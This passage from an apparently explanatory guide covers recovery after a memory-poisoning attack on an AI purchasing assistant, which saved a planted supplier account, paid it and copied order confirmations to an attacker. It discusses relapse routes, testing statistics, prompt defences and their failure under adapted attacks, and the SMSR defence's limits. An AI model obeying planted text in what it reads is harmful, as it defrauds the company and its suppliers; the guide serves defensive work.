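| 60 days | all 200 |

Holding every payment for 60 days would leave all the suppliers unpaid during that time, and the packaging supplier noticed the fraud because it had not been paid.

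A shorter delay is worthwhile if someone uses the time to check. If the software had held the first payment for one day because the account was new, an employee could have phoned the supplier before any money left. The order confirmations would need a separate check, such as holding the first message to any new address.

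## Checking that the recovery worked and the instruction does not return

Suppose that by day 75 the company has restored the assistant to day −10, replayed the lost work and begun the outside repairs, and that no false payment has gone out since. The lack of false payments is weak evidence that the recovery worked, because the original note went unnoticed for 60 days.

### Ways back in

A clean memory can easily pick up the same instruction again from somewhere else. The company can check each likely route:

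| Route to a relapse | Check |
|---|---|
| The letter is still in the mailbox, or a web page carries the same text | Search the mailbox, its archive and shared folders for the sender, the account number and the attacker's address. Let an isolated copy of the assistant do a day's ordinary reading, and inspect what it saves. |
| Another agent's store holds a copy | List every agent that exchanged records with the assistant after day −10. Search their stores, and ask each agent for the supplier's bank details. |
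| An employee pastes an old answer back in | Search chats, documents and spreadsheets for the account number. Send the isolated copy a message containing it, and see whether the assistant tries to pay. |
| The old restore point lacks filters and fixes added since | Compare the software and settings with a list of changes since day −10. Rerun the test for each fix. |
| Someone later restores a contaminated snapshot | Label those snapshots as evidence, and confirm that the restore program refuses them. |

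Deleting the letter would destroy evidence, so the company should move it to a store that no agent can read. The company can't delete somebody else's web page, but it can block the address, which helps until the attacker publishes the text at another one.

*Always-On Agents* warns that recovery can itself introduce new corruption. Restoring a snapshot can revive old permissions, and it can also remove fixes made after the snapshot was taken. If the company wrote a mail filter on day 61 in response to the letter, the day −10 snapshot doesn't include it. Missing fixes are easy to overlook because the restored assistant seems to work normally.

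### Looking for leftover copies

A search for the account number should ignore spaces and punctuation and include attachments, since an invoice may show the number only in an image. The search will still miss paraphrases, so a person or a separate model has to read the supplier records for meaning.

There may be many copies to find. *MemoryDojo* tested attack text tuned to each of five memory systems. In 37 to 63% of the later sessions in which the agent retrieved that text, depending on the system, at least one retrieved copy came from a session after the original injection. A survey of self-evolving agents by Chen and colleagues cites SkillJack, where 80% of the attacks that worked through a skill file on one system survived the deletion of the source record.

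Gao and colleagues describe a check in which they delete the planted record from the store, run the search again and compare the agent's new answer with the old one. Rerunning the search matters because many memory systems return a fixed number of records, so the next most similar record replaces the deleted one, and it could be a copy.

### Testing with requests like those in the incident

Behavioural tests can reveal a copy that nobody recognised if the requests resemble those that triggered the original harm. In *Hidden in Memory*, when the attacker's goal was an action, GPT-5.4 retrieved the planted memory for 98% of related requests but only 13% of unrelated ones. Once it had the memory, it did what the attacker wanted in 83% of related cases and 14% of unrelated ones.

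Multiplying these rates gives about 81% for related requests and 2% for unrelated ones. If the planted memory is still in place, three trials with related requests would all come back clean less than 1% of the time, while even 100 trials with unrelated requests would all come back clean about 16% of the time.

The company should ask the restored assistant, in new sessions and with varied wording, to pay the packaging supplier, look up the supplier's bank details and send an order confirmation. A good answer straight after a correction is weak evidence of recovery, because the agents Xu and colleagues tested relapsed on later tasks while the bad record remained in memory.

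Testers should also log which records the assistant retrieves. In the 310 attack cases that Chen and colleagues ran on OpenClaw and Hermes, the agent recalled the malicious content in 76% of cases on average, but went on to cause harm in only 50% of all cases. A tester who looked only for harm would have missed about a third of the cases in which the agent recalled the malicious content.

SkillMisevo-Bench, a benchmark described in the survey by Chen and colleagues, found the same gap in agents that write their own skills. Unsafe skills appeared in all 21 set-ups and the agent retrieved them in 19, but harm occurred in a new session in only 15.

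The tests should include ordinary work too. The survey describes a repair method, SafeEvolve, that reduced harm in fresh sessions from 21% to 4%. Success on legitimate tasks in those sessions also fell, from 53% to 41%.

### What 100 clean trials prove

Suppose the assistant relapses in a share $p$ of relevant sessions. As in the tests of old snapshots, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the relapse rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

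$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded. The assistant runs about 70 sessions a week. Suppose 50 of them are relevant because they involve supplier records or payments.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the relapse rate | Expected relapses a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 5 |
| 100 | 3% | 1.5 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.15 |
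| 7,800 | 0.04% | 0.02, or one a year |

After 100 clean trials, the true relapse rate may well be zero, but it could be as high as 3%, which would mean 1.5 relapses a week. Lowering that bound to one relapse a year takes 7,800 clean trials. At five minutes each, that is 650 hours of running time, although the trials can run side by side if each starts from its own copy of the memory.

If one trial fails, the company has to find the cause before it starts the count again. At a true relapse rate of 1%, a batch of 100 trials has no failures 37% of the time, so a tester who allows three attempts without fixing anything will get at least one clean batch about 75% of the time.

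### When nobody knows the trigger

The bound applies only to the kinds of request in the trials. Suppose a share $u$ of real sessions involves requests unlike any that the company tested. In the worst case, the assistant relapses in every one of those sessions, so the overall bound rises to

$$(1-u)\frac{3}{n}+u.$$

If $u$ is 2%, the bound after 100 clean trials is 4.9% instead of 3%. More trials of the same kind can't bring the bound below 2%, which is one session a week. The worst case is pessimistic, but these tests can't rule it out.

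Testers could draw requests at random from the company's logs, so they wouldn't have to guess which kinds matter. The 3% bound then applies to the normal mix of work. But if a trigger occurs in one session in 1,000, a random sample of 100 will miss it about 90% of the time, and a single large payment could still be very costly.

Low rates like these are realistic. In one *MemoryDojo* experiment, the memory contained about 50 harmless conversations before the attack. Across the five systems, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 0 to 5.3% of later sessions. On the system with the 5.3% rate, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of the runs.

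The same experiment is a reason to test with the full restored memory. On one of the systems, Letta, the attack succeeded in about 15% of later sessions when the memory started empty, but in none when it started with the old conversations. Tests on a trimmed copy of the memory could therefore give very different results from normal use.

### Closing the entrance with stricter prompts

The company also has to stop the assistant from saving the next malicious letter. *Hidden in Memory* tested standing instructions telling a model not to form memories from outside text. One version used instructions that an automatic method had refined against attacks, and another used simpler instructions with markers around the outside text. The researchers then let the attacker adapt to each defended prompt.

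The table shows how often the attacker managed to plant a false memory about the user's preferences, beliefs or similar matters.

| Model | No defence | Refined prompt, original attack | Refined prompt, adapted attack | Simpler prompt with markers, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0% | 2.6% | 26.4% |
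| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 56.4% |

(For DeepSeek under the refined prompt and adapted attack, the paper gives 21.8% in one place and 25.2% in another.)

The refined prompt blocked almost all attacks on some models, but on Kimi K2.6 the adapted attack raised the success rate from 6.2% to 64.6%. The markers kept the success rate on Kimi K2.6 to 3% but gave DeepSeek little protection. A company therefore can't assume that a prompt that protects one model will protect another, or that it will still work after an attacker has studied it.

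The results may also be too optimistic for a case like the supplier letter. The attacks in these tests used text designed to make the model save a memory, whereas the letter contained a plausible fact that the assistant saved as part of its routine. The defence tests also covered only models that write their own memories, not systems where a separate program writes them afterwards.

The researchers confirmed that models with hardened prompts still saved what users directly asked them to save. But a strict rule against remembering anything from outside mail would make the purchasing assistant much less useful.

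The company can at least show the original letter and reworded versions to an isolated copy of the assistant and count how often it saves the new account. If it never does so in 100 trials, the same 3% bound applies, but only to letters like those in the test.

### A defence with a proven limit

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, proposes a defence that accepts that some planted records will get in, and limits how often they can decide an answer. It works as follows:

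1. When the agent saves a record through the normal route, a trusted server signs it with a secret key. Searches ignore records without a valid signature.
2. For each request, the software finds the 20 signed records most similar to it, draws 5 at random and has the model answer from those. It repeats the draw and the answer until it has five answers.
3. A judge, which is another call to a language model, labels each answer correct, malicious or neither. The software returns an answer with the most common label.

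If $t$ of the $m$ candidate records are planted and each draw takes $k$ of them, the chance that a draw contains no planted record is

$$p_{\text{clean}}=\binom{m-t}{k}\bigg/\binom{m}{k}.$$

With one planted record among 20, this is 75%. For a malicious majority, at least three of the five draws must include the planted record. The chance of that is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}(0.25)^i(0.75)^{5-i}\approx 10.4\%.$$

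This guaranteed limit assumes that the model always obeys a planted record it sees. In 450 trials, the measured rate was 8.0%. In another 150 trials, the attacker only talked to the agent, which saved the false claim itself. SMSR cut the attack's success rate in those trials from 65.3% to 5.3%. However, it makes ten model calls for each request instead of one, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%.

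The guarantee is much weaker than it first appears, for several reasons:

- It deteriorates quickly as copies accumulate. With two planted records among the 20 candidates, the limit is 40.2%, and with three it is 68.4%. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, 23 of the 50 records that the agent fetched came from the attacker. Applied to those 50, the formula gives a limit above 99.9%.
- The signature proves only that a record came through the normal route. The purchasing assistant wrote the supplier note itself, so the note would have a valid signature.
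- The judge has to recognise a malicious answer. In the tests, each question had a known correct answer and a known malicious one. A judge that had never seen the supplier's real account number would probably have no way to spot the false one.
- With three labels, two malicious answers can tie with two correct ones. The limit holds only if the software never resolves such a tie in the attacker's favour.

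Sharma tested questions about an invented company's policies, not payments. A-MemGuard, an older defence with no guarantee, did about as well in the same tests, at 3.8%. So the reason to prefer SMSR is its proof, not a lower measured rate.

The signatures could be particularly useful after a recovery. Changing the secret key invalidates every earlier signature, so the company could use the new key to sign only the records it has checked. The assistant would then ignore any leftover copy of the instruction with an old signature. For payments, a human-verified list of accounts is still the stronger protection, because it doesn't depend on the assistant's memory or a model's assessment of that memory.

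### Returning the assistant to service

A clean test immediately after a repair does not show that the repair will last. In their survey, Chen and colleagues propose letting the agent learn again for a set number of updates and then repeating the same tests. They do not present this as an established method, but it suits an assistant that writes new memories every day.

The company could restore the assistant's powers in stages. The thresholds below are illustrative.

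| Stage | What the assistant may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy | use dummy services and save memories | 100 clean trials; no known planted text in any store; bank details match signed contracts |
| Drafting | read live mail and draft payments and messages for employees to send | 100 relevant drafts with no unexplained account or recipient; a second clean set of isolated trials on the updated memory |
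| Limited mail | write to approved addresses | two weeks with no attempt to write to any other address |
| Limited payments | pay verified accounts, up to a daily limit | one full payment cycle, with suppliers confirming that the money arrived |
| Normal service | do its usual work, with the account checks still in place | regular repeat tests |

At 50 relevant sessions a week, the drafting stage takes about two weeks. It gives the same 3% bound as the isolated trials, but for the real mix of requests, including kinds the testers didn't think of. This works only if employees check every draft against something other than the assistant's own notes.

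The company should take a snapshot at the start of each stage, so that a relapse costs only the work done since then.

### When to reopen the incident

The company should decide in advance what will reopen the incident. Any of these would be reason enough:

- The assistant drafts a payment to the false account or tries to copy mail to the attacker's address.
- Planted text turns up in a store that the company had recorded as clean.
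- Investigators find an attacker's letter from before day −10, so the restore point may be contaminated.
- Another agent that exchanged records with the assistant shows the same behaviour.
- A supplier or employee disputes a record and the company can't trace its source.

The company should first stop the assistant and preserve the evidence, as it did on day 60. Investigators then have to find out whether an old copy of the instruction survived or a new one arrived. If an old copy survived, they missed a record or chose the wrong restore point, and a further rollback may be necessary. If the attacker sent a new letter, rolling back further won't help until the company blocks the route it came through. The survey recommends recording a relapse of unknown origin separately from one traced to the original incident.

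The survey also recommends letting users challenge a repair after the company has declared it complete. While someone reviews the challenge, the agent should stop relying on the disputed record or give it less weight. The user who raised the challenge should be able to see the outcome.

### What the closing report should admit

An attacker needs only one working route, so a claim of full recovery has to cover every place from which the instruction could return. The survey by Chen and colleagues therefore recommends limiting the claim to the derived records that investigators found. The investigators' report should list what they deleted and why, the stores and derived records they checked, the tests they ran, any remaining matches or relapses, and the places they couldn't inspect.

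For the purchasing company, a defensible claim would be that it restored the assistant to day −10, found no known planted text in the stores it searched, and saw no relapse in 100 trials with supplier and invoice requests. It could add that the relapse rate for such requests is probably below 3%. The report should also state the gaps:

- The company has no session logs from before day −30, so it can't rule out an earlier injection.
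- It tested only certain kinds of request, and another trigger may exist.
- It searched its own stores, but not those of suppliers or other outside parties that received the assistant's messages.
- It can't inspect any copies of old sessions that the model's provider may hold.
- It doesn't know what the attacker has done with the 20 order confirmations.
- It interviewed the employees named in the retrieval logs, but others may have acted on something the assistant told a colleague.
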